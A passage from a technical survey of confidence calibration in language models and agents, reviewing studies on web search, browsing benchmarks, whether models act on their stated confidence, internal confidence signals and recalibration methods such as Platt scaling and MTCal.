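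### Turning search on and off

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested commercial models on the same 783 factual questions with search off and on. All the facts dated from before the models' training cutoffs, so the models could in principle have known them. With search on, each model could choose to search up to twice per question or not at all. The models stated their confidence as a number between 0 and 1. The paper's original version covered GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and a revision added GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

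Search made the models much more accurate. GPT-5-mini went from 52% to 85% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 41% to 75%. But calibration got worse in all four models:

| | Accuracy, search on | ECE, off → on | Brier score, off → on | ECE and Brier score if always stating 100%, search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.6% | 0.10 → 0.27 | 0.11 → 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.7% | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.17 → 0.33 | 0.25 |
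| GPT-5 | 90.7% | 0.10 → 0.17 | 0.15 → 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.8% | 0.08 → 0.21 | 0.16 → 0.41 | 0.13 |

Overconfidence can't account for all of the error in these figures, although Kale concludes that search makes the models systematically overconfident. GPT-5 was right 90.7% of the time with search, so overconfidence could add at most 9.3 points to its ECE, even if it stated 100% for every answer. Its ECE was 17 points, so nearly 8 points must come from confidence that was too low. All four models had a higher ECE than they would have had by always stating 100%.

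The models may really have doubted many correct answers after searching, or a program may have misread some of the confidence values. Other figures in the paper are also inconsistent. It reports 131 wrong answers from GPT-5 on questions where the model searched, but an accuracy of 90.7% would mean only 73 wrong answers in the whole set. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that search harms calibration, and it doesn't show that search causes overconfidence.

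GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated their confidence on 100 questions under an instruction and a reworded version of it. The two sets of confidence values had correlations of 0.85 and 0.88 with search off, and 0.84 and 0.86 with it on. This suggests the values are not random, but correlation, like AUROC, doesn't detect a shift in their overall level.

Noisy sources explain only some of the errors, and a cleaner web wouldn't fix the most common problem, which was the model's own search query. Two annotators examined samples of wrong answers that followed a search. For these fixed facts, they traced 50–60% of the errors to a poor query, 23–40% to poor sources and 11–17% to misreading good evidence. In one example, a model looking for Mozambique's president in 1996 relied on an accurate newspaper article from 1975 and named the country's first president.

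Forecasting gives a more favorable picture of search. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, had ten models predict the outcomes of 150 questions from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. The models included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each made predictions at five points in a market's life, with and without web search. The researchers compared the models' Brier scores with the market's:

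$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}_{\text{model}}}{\text{Brier}_{\text{market}}}$$

A skill of 0 matches the market, and a negative skill is worse. Search improved overall skill for all ten models, raising Claude Opus 4.5 from about −0.59 to −0.07, though none beat the market overall. The gains were generally largest on the last day, when news often makes the outcome much clearer.

Search still made forecasts worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time. It helped every model on economics and sports but hurt seven of the ten on politics. GPT-5.2 almost matched the market on politics without search (−0.005) but did far worse with search (−0.484). The paper gives no confidence intervals, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

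A better Brier score can come from more informative forecasts as well as from better calibration, so these results don't contradict the evidence of overconfidence in wrong answers. The tasks also differ, because a forecasting model gives a probability for an event, while a question-answering model picks an answer and then rates its confidence in it. The forecasting model may be less biased toward one outcome because it hasn't already picked one.

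Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, report an even larger benefit, with accuracy of 89.3% for models that searched, compared with 48.7% for reasoning models. But their models had to judge how confident experts were in scientific claims, which they may be able to look up by searching, so the result is weak evidence on whether search helps a model judge its own answers.

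### Too confident, but useful for ranking

An agent's stated confidence can be far too high and still help an overseer choose which answers to check. *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. The agents stated a confidence from 0 to 100 with their final answers. When they stated less than 70%, they were almost never right, and at 90–94% neither was right more than 53% of the time. Above 95%, their accuracy was more than twice their overall average, which was about 30% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

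An overseer could therefore safely discard answers given with less than 70% confidence. These answers may have been especially poor because the prompt told the agents to assume that every question had an answer and never to reply that they couldn't find one. An agent that had found nothing had to guess, and could signal this by stating low confidence.

Ou and colleagues used the ranking by having an agent start again whenever its confidence was below a threshold, up to ten times. They chose the threshold on separate questions, so the method didn't require the numbers to be calibrated. Restarting raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 33.8% to 52.1% with an average of 3.8 attempts, compared with 47.5% for taking the most common answer from ten attempts. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved from 29.5% to 41.3% with an average of 5.7 attempts, compared with 36.7% for the most common of ten answers.

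This fits the high AUROC that Li and colleagues found at the end of web research, but not the results for the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested. Those agents were overconfident, and their estimates barely separated correct patches from incorrect ones. The type of question may explain the difference. People who write BrowseComp-style questions start from an answer and add clues that make it hard to find but easy to verify. An agent that finds a page matching every clue has good reason to be confident, whereas a finished patch can look right and still fail. Confidence may therefore be less useful for ranking answers in open-ended research, where no single page confirms the answer.

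A high number of searches may be another sign that an answer is wrong. On Lee and colleagues' Korean questions, GPT-5.5 averaged 7.1 searches when it was right and 9.2 when it was wrong, out of a maximum of ten. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 7.5 and 9.8. The extra searches probably don't cause most of these errors, since harder questions take more searching. The Korean model A.X-4.0 showed the opposite pattern, searching less when it was wrong.

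### Calibration errors on browsing benchmarks

In *BrowseComp-ZH*, Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) tested models and commercial search products on 289 hard questions about Chinese subjects. They calculated ECE with five bins and reported it as a percentage.

| *BrowseComp-ZH*, 2025 | Search | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | No | 29.1% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 23.2% | 59% |
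| DeepSeek, Deep Think | Yes | 7.6% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 8.7% | 72% |
| DeepSeek, standard | Yes | 4.8% | 66% |
| Perplexity, Research | Yes | 22.6% | 53% |
| Doubao, Deep Search | Yes | 26.0% | 61% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Yes | 42.9% | 9% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that search increases calibration error, citing the rise from 59% to 65% for DeepSeek-R1. But the model's accuracy fell by almost 16 points, much more than its calibration error rose, so if all of that error was overconfidence, its average confidence fell from about 82% to 73%. The researchers suspect that the model relied on unreliable search results over what it had learned in training. DeepSeek's products also searched only once per question, which was rarely enough for questions with several clues. The standard version with search had a slightly lower calibration error than DeepSeek-V3 without it.

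OpenAI Deep Research was an exception, with a calibration error of 9%. This means its average confidence was within 9 points of its accuracy, so it must have stated low confidence on many questions. A browsing agent can therefore be fairly well calibrated even when it fails more than half the time. Some of the other systems' calibration errors may be overstated, because the grading prompt counted a missing confidence as 100%.

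The 2026 Korean benchmark compares newer models, all using the same search service on the same 300 questions. The researchers again calculated ECE with five bins.

| *K-BROWSECOMP*, 2026 | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.7% | 31.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 30.7% | 37.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.7% | 27.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.0% | 17.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.3% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 12.0% | 47.9% |
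| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 11.3% | 56.6% |

The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. GPT-5.4-mini, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were right about equally often, but their calibration errors ranged from 18% to 38%. The questions and search service were also nearly the same, so the difference must come largely from how each model uses the confidence scale. These errors are lower than most from 2025, but the questions and search tools differ too much for the comparison to show progress.

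The difficulty of a benchmark also limits how overconfident a model can appear. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have reported accuracies of 84.4% and 83.4% on the original BrowseComp, so their calibration errors there would be only about 16% and 17% even if they stated 100% confidence in every answer. On the Korean questions, stating 100% every time would give errors of 54% and 70%.

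## Do models act on the confidence they state?

An agent that states 30% confidence should act accordingly, perhaps by searching for more evidence, asking a person or declining the task. When a model writes its confidence and its decision in the same reply, the two are nearly always consistent. They are less consistent when researchers measure confidence in one chat and observe the model's actions in another, and in one betting experiment some models acted against their own forecasts more often than not. Stated confidence may also predict whether a model will stand by its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

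### Betting, searching and facing a challenge

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) measured models' confidence in isolation and then gave the same models tasks to perform. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The betting test used 366 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all of which opened after the models' training data ended. A model first gave its probability that an event would happen. In a separate chat, it saw the market's odds and had $100 to bet. If the model's probability of "yes" is $p$ and the market's is $m$, it should bet on "yes" whenever $p$ is higher than $m$. A model with instructions to maximize its average winnings should then bet everything. One with instructions to maximize the logarithm of its wealth, which makes large losses count for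 more, should bet the fraction

$$f = \frac{p - m}{1 - m}.$$

With a forecast of 0.554 and a market probability of 0.454, that comes to 18.3% of its money.

Every model except Gemma reliably picked the right side in a practice market on a fair coin, so these models could do the task. On the real questions, no model bet in line with its own forecast more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their forecasts more than half the time. Each model mostly chose the same side under both sets of instructions, so the bets weren't random.

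The experiment may exaggerate the gap, though. The betting prompt told the model to form its own estimate before betting, but Pal and colleagues compared the bets only with the model's earlier forecasts. A bet that contradicted the earlier forecast could therefore have matched the new estimate. Random differences between the two estimates would pull the match rate down toward 50% but not below it, so something else probably pushed the GPT models toward one side. The worked example in the prompt may have done so, since the sample prompt in the paper's appendix shows a bet on "yes" and none on "no". The coin-toss prompt had an example of each.

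In the search test, the models answered 400 trivia questions and could call a search tool instead of answering. They were told that the tool was reliably correct and that they should use it only if they were unsure. The researchers sorted the questions into ten groups by confidence and calculated a rank correlation between confidence and the share of questions answered without searching. A score of 1 means the model searched less at every step up in confidence, and 0 means there was no pattern. Most scores were positive but well below 1. They were close to 0 for Mistral Small's stated confidence and for Llama 3.1 8B's P(True). The score reflects only the order of the groups, so a model whose search rate fell steadily from 12% to 10% across the ten groups would also get a 1.

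The challenge test, in which a user told the model that its answer was incorrect, used the same kind of score. A consistent model would keep answers it had given with high confidence more often than those it had given with low confidence.

| Consistency when challenged | P(True) | Sampled confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | – |
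| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | – |
| Mistral Small | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.59 |

Llama 3.1 8B's score averaged 0.04 over four sets of questions, but it scored −0.89 on factual questions and 0.99 on school mathematics. This test didn't use stated confidence, so it can't show whether the models would have acted on a number they had written.

Pal and colleagues conclude that good calibration barely predicts consistent behavior, because the correlation between the two averaged only 0.17. But this average combines four correlations for betting, which ranged from −0.46 to 0.25, with two for the search tool, which were 0.46 and 0.69. The better-calibrated models therefore tended to search more sensibly. Each figure is a rank correlation across only seven models, and would have to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant. Seven models are too few to show whether calibration matters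 for behavior. An overseer who needs an agent to search when it is unsure should measure how often it searches at each level of confidence, because a good calibration score doesn't guarantee that it will search when unsure.

### The contract experiment

Barkan and colleagues found the usual overconfidence in models' coding forecasts, but they got a more reassuring result when they offered the models paid work. Each model received nine contracts in a row, each for one Python problem. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined, with all earlier contracts and results still in the conversation. Half the problems came from a set that every model had solved and half from a set that every model had failed. A model that accepted every contract would therefore break even on average, while one that accepted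 only the problems it could solve would average 50 cents per contract offered.

Since a success earns as much as a failure costs, a model that maximizes profit should accept whenever its chance of success is above 50%. The researchers fitted a confidence threshold to each model's decisions, letting the threshold vary with the profit so far. These thresholds predicted nearly all of every model's decisions. In this sense the models acted on the confidence they stated, and they made poor decisions because that confidence was too high.

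GPT-4.1 stayed highly overconfident through all nine contracts and made almost no profit. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of those offered, and its profits rose. Its AUROC hadn't improved, so it was accepting fewer contracts without getting better at recognizing which problems it could solve. All the models continued to predict success more than half the time, even after failing half the problems they had seen.

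The threshold test is lenient because if a model accepts 95% of contracts, a threshold of zero reproduces 95% of its decisions, whatever confidence it states. The result is more informative for a model like Claude Sonnet 3.5, which declined about half of the contracts.

The models also required more than a 50% chance of success before they accepted, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. A rational decision-maker can be risk-averse, but the prompt set profit as the goal and included an instruction to decline any contract the models weren't confident about. A model that declines an even-money bet at a stated 70% may be avoiding risk, or it may be acting as if its chance were lower than 70%. Claude Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell much further than its stated chance of success, which fits both explanations. If the model was discounting its own estimate, that would also be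 a gap between stated confidence and action, but a helpful one.

If the contract results hold more widely, an overseer can use an agent's stated confidence to predict what it will attempt. Inflated confidence would then be dangerous because it would lead the agent to take on work it can't do, and anything that lowers stated confidence to a realistic level should also improve the agent's decisions.

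### Does asking in the same reply explain the difference?

Barkan and colleagues asked the model for its estimate and then its decision on a single line, so the estimate was already in the context when the model wrote "yes" or "no". After "30%", "no" is the natural continuation, even if the model would have accepted the contract without writing a number first. Pal and colleagues measured confidence in a separate chat, so the stated number could not influence the model's action.

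A direct test would offer the same contracts but collect the estimates separately. None of these studies did that, but Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, show that stated confidence can predict a model's decisions even when the two are collected separately. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked each model in a separate call how confident it was in its answers. Later, the models got the same questions with an extra option to abstain. For all four models, stated confidence predicted which questions the model would abstain on, even after the researchers controlled for token-probability confidence and question difficulty.

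GPT-4o's chance of abstaining fell gradually as its confidence rose, by about 12 points for an extra 10 points of token-probability confidence. When the researchers told it to answer only if its confidence was above a given level, it was far more cautious than they had asked. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a required level of only about 46%. An overseer who writes "act only if you are 80% sure" can't assume that the agent will apply that threshold.

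Kumaran, Daw and colleagues also changed Gemma 3 27B's internal activity directly, a technique called steering. They calculated the average difference in activity between confident and doubtful answers, then added or subtracted that difference while the model ran. The model abstained on 28% of questions without steering. This fell to 7% with the strongest push toward confidence and rose to 66.5% with the strongest push away from it. This is good evidence that something in that activity drives the decision to abstain, but it may not be confidence alone. The researchers chose the confident and doubtful cases by how much the model preferred its answer to abstaining, so the difference could partly represent a preference for abstaining.

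The challenge test provides weaker evidence. Pal and colleagues had three open models add a stated confidence to their first answers, so the number was in view when the user objected. Consistency with sampled confidence rose by 0.19, and consistency with P(True) by only 0.01. Most of the 0.19 came from one set of graduate-level science questions, where an instruction to answer succinctly raised consistency nearly as much.

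The contract decisions probably fit the stated confidence so closely because the models were asked for both in one reply. When the two are measured separately, the connection is usually moderate. Asking for both together doesn't explain why the GPT models bet against their forecasts more than half the time.

Extra reasoning probably doesn't explain the better fit in the contract experiment, because the researchers turned reasoning off there, while the betting prompt allowed it. If anything, reasoning seems to bring actions closer to beliefs. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small text maze with a key and a locked door. They used the model's internal activity and its moves to estimate where it believed it was and which positions it preferred, then calculated how much worse each move was than the best available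 one. This loss averaged 0.47 when they forced a move before any reasoning and 0.27 afterwards, even though the estimated beliefs became vaguer. The experiment measured beliefs about the maze, not confidence in an answer. Some of the improvement could also come from the preference estimates, which the researchers inferred from the moves themselves and which predicted moves better after reasoning.

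An agent can also act consistently with a belief that is badly mistaken. In *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite played a version of chess in which either side can secretly transfer royal status from its king to another piece, and capturing the royal piece wins the game. Each turn, the model gave its move and its probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was in the same reply. It captured 62 pieces that it had rated at least 50% likely to be royal, and only one was. These captures were consistent with the model's stated beliefs, although Joshi describes them as a mismatch between belief and action.

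The result probably overstates how bad the model's beliefs were in general, because pieces that can be captured are less likely to be the royal one. Flash-Lite also did very badly on ConfidenceBench. Still, a rule that let the agent act alone whenever its confidence was above 50% would have allowed nearly all of these captures.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether stated confidence is mainly an estimate of being right. A model answered a question and rated its confidence in a separate step. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know". The model didn't know about this choice when it gave the rating. For each confidence measure, Kumaran calculated

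$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{decision}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}.$$

The decision AUROC is the chance that an answer the model kept had higher confidence than one it withdrew. A positive difference means that confidence predicts the model's decision better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

The models without reasoning were Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B. The reasoning models were Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen3 235B with reasoning turned on.

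| | Stated, ten-step verbal scale | Stated, 0–100 | Calibrated token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for correctness, without reasoning | 0.53–0.65 | 0.51–0.68 | 0.62–0.80 |
| Difference Δ, without reasoning (median) | +0.13 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| Difference Δ, without reasoning (range) | +0.05 to +0.26 | −0.05 to +0.25 | −0.06 to +0.14 |
| Difference Δ, reasoning models (median) | +0.16 | not tested | −0.03 |

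The difference for stated confidence was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of reasoning model and question set. For the models without reasoning, the difference remained when Kumaran removed a warning about errors from the prompt. Token probabilities are a less useful comparison for reasoning models because these models have often settled on an answer before they write it.

Stated confidence can still be an estimate of correctness even when the difference is positive. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella whenever she thinks the chance of rain is above 40%. Her forecast perfectly predicts whether she takes the umbrella but imperfectly predicts whether it rains, even though it is an honest forecast of rain. A model that withdraws every answer below some level of confidence would produce the same pattern.

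Kumaran tried to rule out this simple threshold rule with a residual analysis, using token-probability confidence as a stand-in for the model's evidence about its answer. A straight-line fit predicts each stated confidence from that evidence, and the residual is the stated confidence minus the prediction. If stated confidence were just the evidence plus reporting noise, the residual should predict nothing. If it also contains a readiness to commit, the residual should predict the decision but not correctness.

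In the models without reasoning, the part of verbal-scale confidence that token probabilities did not explain predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). In the reverse analysis, the part of the token probabilities that stated confidence did not explain predicted both (0.63 for the decision and 0.69 for correctness). Stated confidence therefore contains something that affects what the model does with an answer but does not indicate whether the answer is right.

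This extra component could still be part of a mistaken estimate of correctness. Suppose the woman with the umbrella bases her forecast on a barometer and an aching knee, and the knee is useless for predicting rain. If we remove the barometer's contribution from her forecast, the remainder reflects only her knee, and it predicts whether she takes the umbrella but not whether it rains. A model could likewise judge its answers by a misleading cue, such as how familiar they look, and use that judgment for both its rating and its decision. The residual analysis can't distinguish this from a separate readiness to commit, because an error in the shared judgment would affect the decision as well as the rating. Kumaran accepts that stated confidence may still be a subjective estimate of correctness.

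The internal evidence comes mainly from Gemma 4 31B. A probe read the model's activity just after it answered, before it saw the option to withdraw. The probe predicted whether the model would withdraw its answer with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. The same kind of probe, applied at the end of the question before the model had answered, reached 0.68 for withdrawal and 0.53 for correctness. Much of the signal therefore appears after the model has produced an answer.

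Kumaran then steered the model along the direction in its activity that separated high from low stated confidence, after removing whatever that direction shared with token-probability confidence. Steering toward low confidence made the model withdraw more answers. The effect was smaller in the other direction, perhaps because the model withdrew only about 15% of its answers without steering. These results make it unlikely that the model's stated confidence and its decision to withdraw an answer are related only by coincidence. However, the test covered only one model. In Gemma 3 27B, the directions for stated and token-probability confidence overlapped too much to separate.

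On this view, an agent's "95%" is mostly a prediction that it will stand by its work. The number can be useful before the agent decides whether to submit, because a low one suggests that it would withhold the answer if it could. Once the agent has chosen to submit, the number probably adds less, because the choice already reflects much of the same information.

### How the model produces the number

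A model could work out its confidence only when asked, or automatically as it answers. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found evidence that models do this automatically, mainly in Gemma 3 27B answering trivia questions. The important position is the line break right after the answer. A language model processes each token without access to later text, so the request for confidence that follows can't affect what the model computes at the line break.

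The researchers copied the internal activity at this line break from an answer with low stated confidence to one with high stated confidence. The second answer's stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer hadn't changed. Copying activity between two high-confidence answers had much less effect, and changing the next token had none.

The researchers also blocked the flow of information between positions. Stopping the model from looking back at the question and answer as it wrote its rating changed the rating about 10% of the time, no more than in a control test. Stopping it from looking back at the line break changed the rating about 21% of the time. The model seems to gather information from the answer, store it at the line break and retrieve it when it gives the rating. The effects are modest, and the researchers describe this as the main route, not the only one.

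The stored signal is also more than a summary of token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activity at the line break explained 38%. This fits the finding that stated confidence contains information that token probabilities don't.

Most of these tests used short answers with no visible reasoning. The same pattern largely held in the reasoning model Magistral Small, though its confidence signal was spread across more of the text. Nobody has shown what happens at the end of an agentic task, where the answer may be dozens of edits to different files.

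In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained two probes on the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. One predicted how often a model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and the other predicted its stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. The two probes relied on nearly perpendicular directions in the model's activity, with a cosine similarity that stayed below 0.04 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical). Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information needed to state a well-calibrated confidence but does not use it.

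Perpendicular directions can carry related information. Height and weight have perpendicular axes on a chart, even though taller people tend to weigh more. The perpendicular directions therefore show that the model represents accuracy and stated confidence separately, but the evidence that the stated numbers don't follow the accuracy signal is their poor calibration. The accuracy probe also reads the model's activity before the model answers, so it may mostly detect how hard the question is. And because the probe learned from the correct answers, it may extract information that the model never uses to judge its chances.

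The researchers also compared a prompt that asked only for confidence with one that asked the model to rate its confidence and solve the problem. They measured the directions in the model's activity that separated high from low stated confidence and high from low accuracy. The cosine similarity between these directions reached +0.26 with the confidence-only prompt and −0.63 with the combined prompt, so they were weakly aligned in the first case and opposed in the second. The researchers call this "reasoning contamination", but the name is doubtful because the combined prompt in their appendix asks for the confidence rating first, and they measured the activity at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The change must have come from the request to do both tasks or from some other difference between the prompts.

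If Miao and Ungar are right, an agent that overstates its confidence may still have better information about its chances of success. An overseer with access to the model's internal activity might be able to read that information directly, but one who sees only text can't.

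## Can recalibration, repeated sampling or internal signals give a better number?

All three can give a better number. Recalibration takes little computation and corrects the average level of confidence in one format, but it can't make confidence scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Repeated sampling and internal signals can, but sampling multiplies the computation a task needs, and internal signals require access that customers of commercial models usually lack. Researchers have often tested these methods on new questions, but rarely in a new interaction format.

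### How recalibration works

Recalibration uses a record of past answers to translate the confidence a model reports into the accuracy an overseer should expect. The overseer collects a few hundred questions with known answers, puts them to the model in the format it will use, and notes each confidence and whether the answer was right. A program then fits a curve from confidence to accuracy. One common curve, Platt scaling, is

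$$p' = \sigma\!\left(a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right)$$

where $p$ is the reported confidence, $p'$ is the corrected one, and $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability. The program chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit the record. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = -0.5$, for example, 95% becomes 73% and 80% becomes 55%. The overseer checks the curve on answers left out of the fitting, then applies it to new ones.

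Temperature scaling is a simpler version that fixes $b$ at zero. It can pull confidence towards 50% but never past it, so it can't fully correct a model that is usually confident and usually wrong.

The record used for recalibration has to come from the format in use. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence on trivia questions had an error of 22 points on first answers and 42 points after a persuasive message. If all of this error is overconfidence, a correction learned on first answers subtracts 22 points on average, which leaves an error of 20 points after persuasion. When the model states 90% after persuasion, the corrected figure is 68%, but only 48% of its answers are right. An overseer who accepts every answer with a corrected figure above 60% would accept all of these. Applying the correction for persuaded answers to first answers would instead make the model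 20 points underconfident.

A correction fitted to one prompt can fail when the prompt changes. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), the researchers set a confidence threshold to keep the risk of error within 10%. The risk stayed within that limit, at 7.8%, when they rephrased the prompt in formal academic language, but rose to 20.3% when they asked for step-by-step reasoning. Refitting the threshold on a few hundred labeled examples from the reasoning prompt lowered the risk to 6.7%.

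Rewording only the request for confidence seems to do less harm. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) tested recalibration on eight models that judge other models' answers. Across three wordings of the request, the Brier scores after recalibration differed by 0.03 or less on average. But recalibration can't help when a reply has no usable number, and the share of such replies ranged from 1.8% to 10.7%.

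### What recalibration can't add

A recalibration curve that always rises leaves AUROC unchanged. So when AUROC is close to 0.5, the best such a curve can do is give nearly every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy.

In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) report that DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B solved 22.5% of 200 tasks on the Linux command line. After recalibration, its token-probability confidence had an almost perfect ECE of 0.006, but its AUROC was 0.482, no better than chance at ranking solved tasks above failed ones. Its Brier score was 0.175, about the same as the 0.174 (0.225 × 0.775) that a program would have scored if it assigned 22.5% confidence to every task.

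If an overseer had time to check only half of those runs, checking the half with the lowest confidence would catch about half of the 155 failures, no more than checking a random half. The overseer could conclude from the recalibrated number that this agent shouldn't work unsupervised on such tasks, but a count of past successes would support the same conclusion.

A model can also partly recalibrate itself if the prompt contains its record. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *REHEARSE*, had models play a game of 50 multiple-choice questions in which the points won or lost depended on confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer earned 55 points and a wrong one lost 87. At 99%, the amounts were 60 and 187. They then put the scored record in front of each new question and asked for step-by-step reasoning. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, o3-mini, Gemma 3 27B and gpt-oss-20b on academic questions,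 trivia and school mathematics.

Average ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.130. Most of the drop came from the reasoning, which alone lowered ECE to 0.166 and also made the models much more accurate. Adding the game to the reasoning lowered ECE further but also lowered AUROC from 0.692 to 0.677. So the record mostly changed the level of confidence, as an ordinary correction would. The game needs 50 questions with known answers, although Fang and colleagues describe the method as needing no labeled calibration set.

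### A calibrator for conversations

Zhang and colleagues, who measured the effect of persuasion, also built MTCal to correct confidence at each turn of a conversation. This small neural network computes a confidence from the model's internal activity. To train it, they grouped the answers from each turn by token-probability confidence and used the share of right answers in each group as the target for every answer in that group. They used 800 questions from each question set for training, 200 for choosing the best version and 1,000 for testing.

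For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, MTCal had an ECE of 0.050 on first answers and 0.023 after a persuasive message. A version trained on all turns together, without MTCal's separate treatment of turns, had an ECE of 0.213 after the first persuasive message, although its overall ECE was only 0.084. Across three models and three question sets, ECE at that turn averaged 0.152 for the pooled version and 0.045 for MTCal. An overseer who checks calibration only on a mixture of formats could easily miss this error.

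The paper doesn't report AUROC, so it is less clear how well MTCal separates right answers from wrong ones. MTCal's Brier scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.228, and the highest is close to the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 50% would get.

When the researchers trained MTCal on trivia and tested it on science and search questions, calibration got only slightly worse. But the test conversations used the same eight persuasive messages, and the answers were still one to four words long. This is good evidence that MTCal works on new subjects, but it provides no evidence about new formats. MTCal also needs access to the model's internal activity, so it can't work with most commercial models.

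One of the paper's side comparisons suggests a simpler remedy. The researchers took the model's answer from a later turn and calculated its token-probability confidence as if it had directly followed the original question. On trivia, this lowered the ECE after persuasion from 0.264 to 0.081 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.334 to 0.247 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.155 to 0.103 for Gemma 2 9B. The method requires no training, and it probably works because a wrong answer that the model adopted under pressure is still improbable when the model sees only the question. But removing the conversation also removes any useful evidence the user supplied.

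### Predictors that read an agent's whole run

An agent's log contains much more material than a single answer. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) present a method called HTC, which summarizes the token probabilities from every step of a run in 48 statistics. These describe how the probabilities change between steps, how much they vary within a step, how they look at the start and end of the run, and how long the run is. A logistic model then converts a weighted sum of the statistics into a probability that the run succeeded.

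The agents ran on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and four open models. The table gives ECE, with AUROC in brackets, for short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and *Humanity's Last Exam*.

| | SimpleQA | GPQA | *Humanity's Last Exam* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121 (0.655) | 0.454 (0.593) | 0.656 (0.614) |
| Token probabilities, last step | 0.101 (0.699) | 0.424 (0.614) | 0.686 (0.604) |
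| The same, with temperature scaling | 0.071 (0.698) | 0.139 (0.610) | 0.436 (0.628) |
| HTC, with a reduced set of statistics | 0.068 (0.752) | 0.102 (0.706) | 0.031 (0.644) |

The largest fall, from 0.656 to 0.031 on *Humanity's Last Exam*, is the least informative. AUROC rose by only 0.03 there, so HTC had mostly matched its confidence to the agents' low success rate on that exam. Temperature scaling did badly on it, probably because it can't lower confidence below 50%. The gains on the other two sets are more useful to an overseer, since AUROC rose by about 0.1 over stated confidence.

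In the transfer tests, the researchers trained HTC on MMLU-Pro and applied it to *Humanity's Last Exam* without further training. Its calibration was much worse than with direct training (ECE of 0.504 versus 0.031), but its ranking was almost the same (AUROC of 0.645 versus 0.644). They attribute this to the difference between multiple-choice reasoning and open-ended answers. A simpler explanation is that HTC's confidence scores still reflected the agents' success rate on the easier questions. If so, recalibrating on a small labeled sample from the new task would correct most of the error, because the ranking is intact.

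HTC trained on SimpleQA transferred well to HotpotQA but poorly to GPQA. On HotpotQA, its ECE was 0.070, slightly better than the 0.082 from direct training. On GPQA, it had worse calibration than direct training (an ECE of 0.304 against 0.102) and worse discrimination (0.629 against 0.706).

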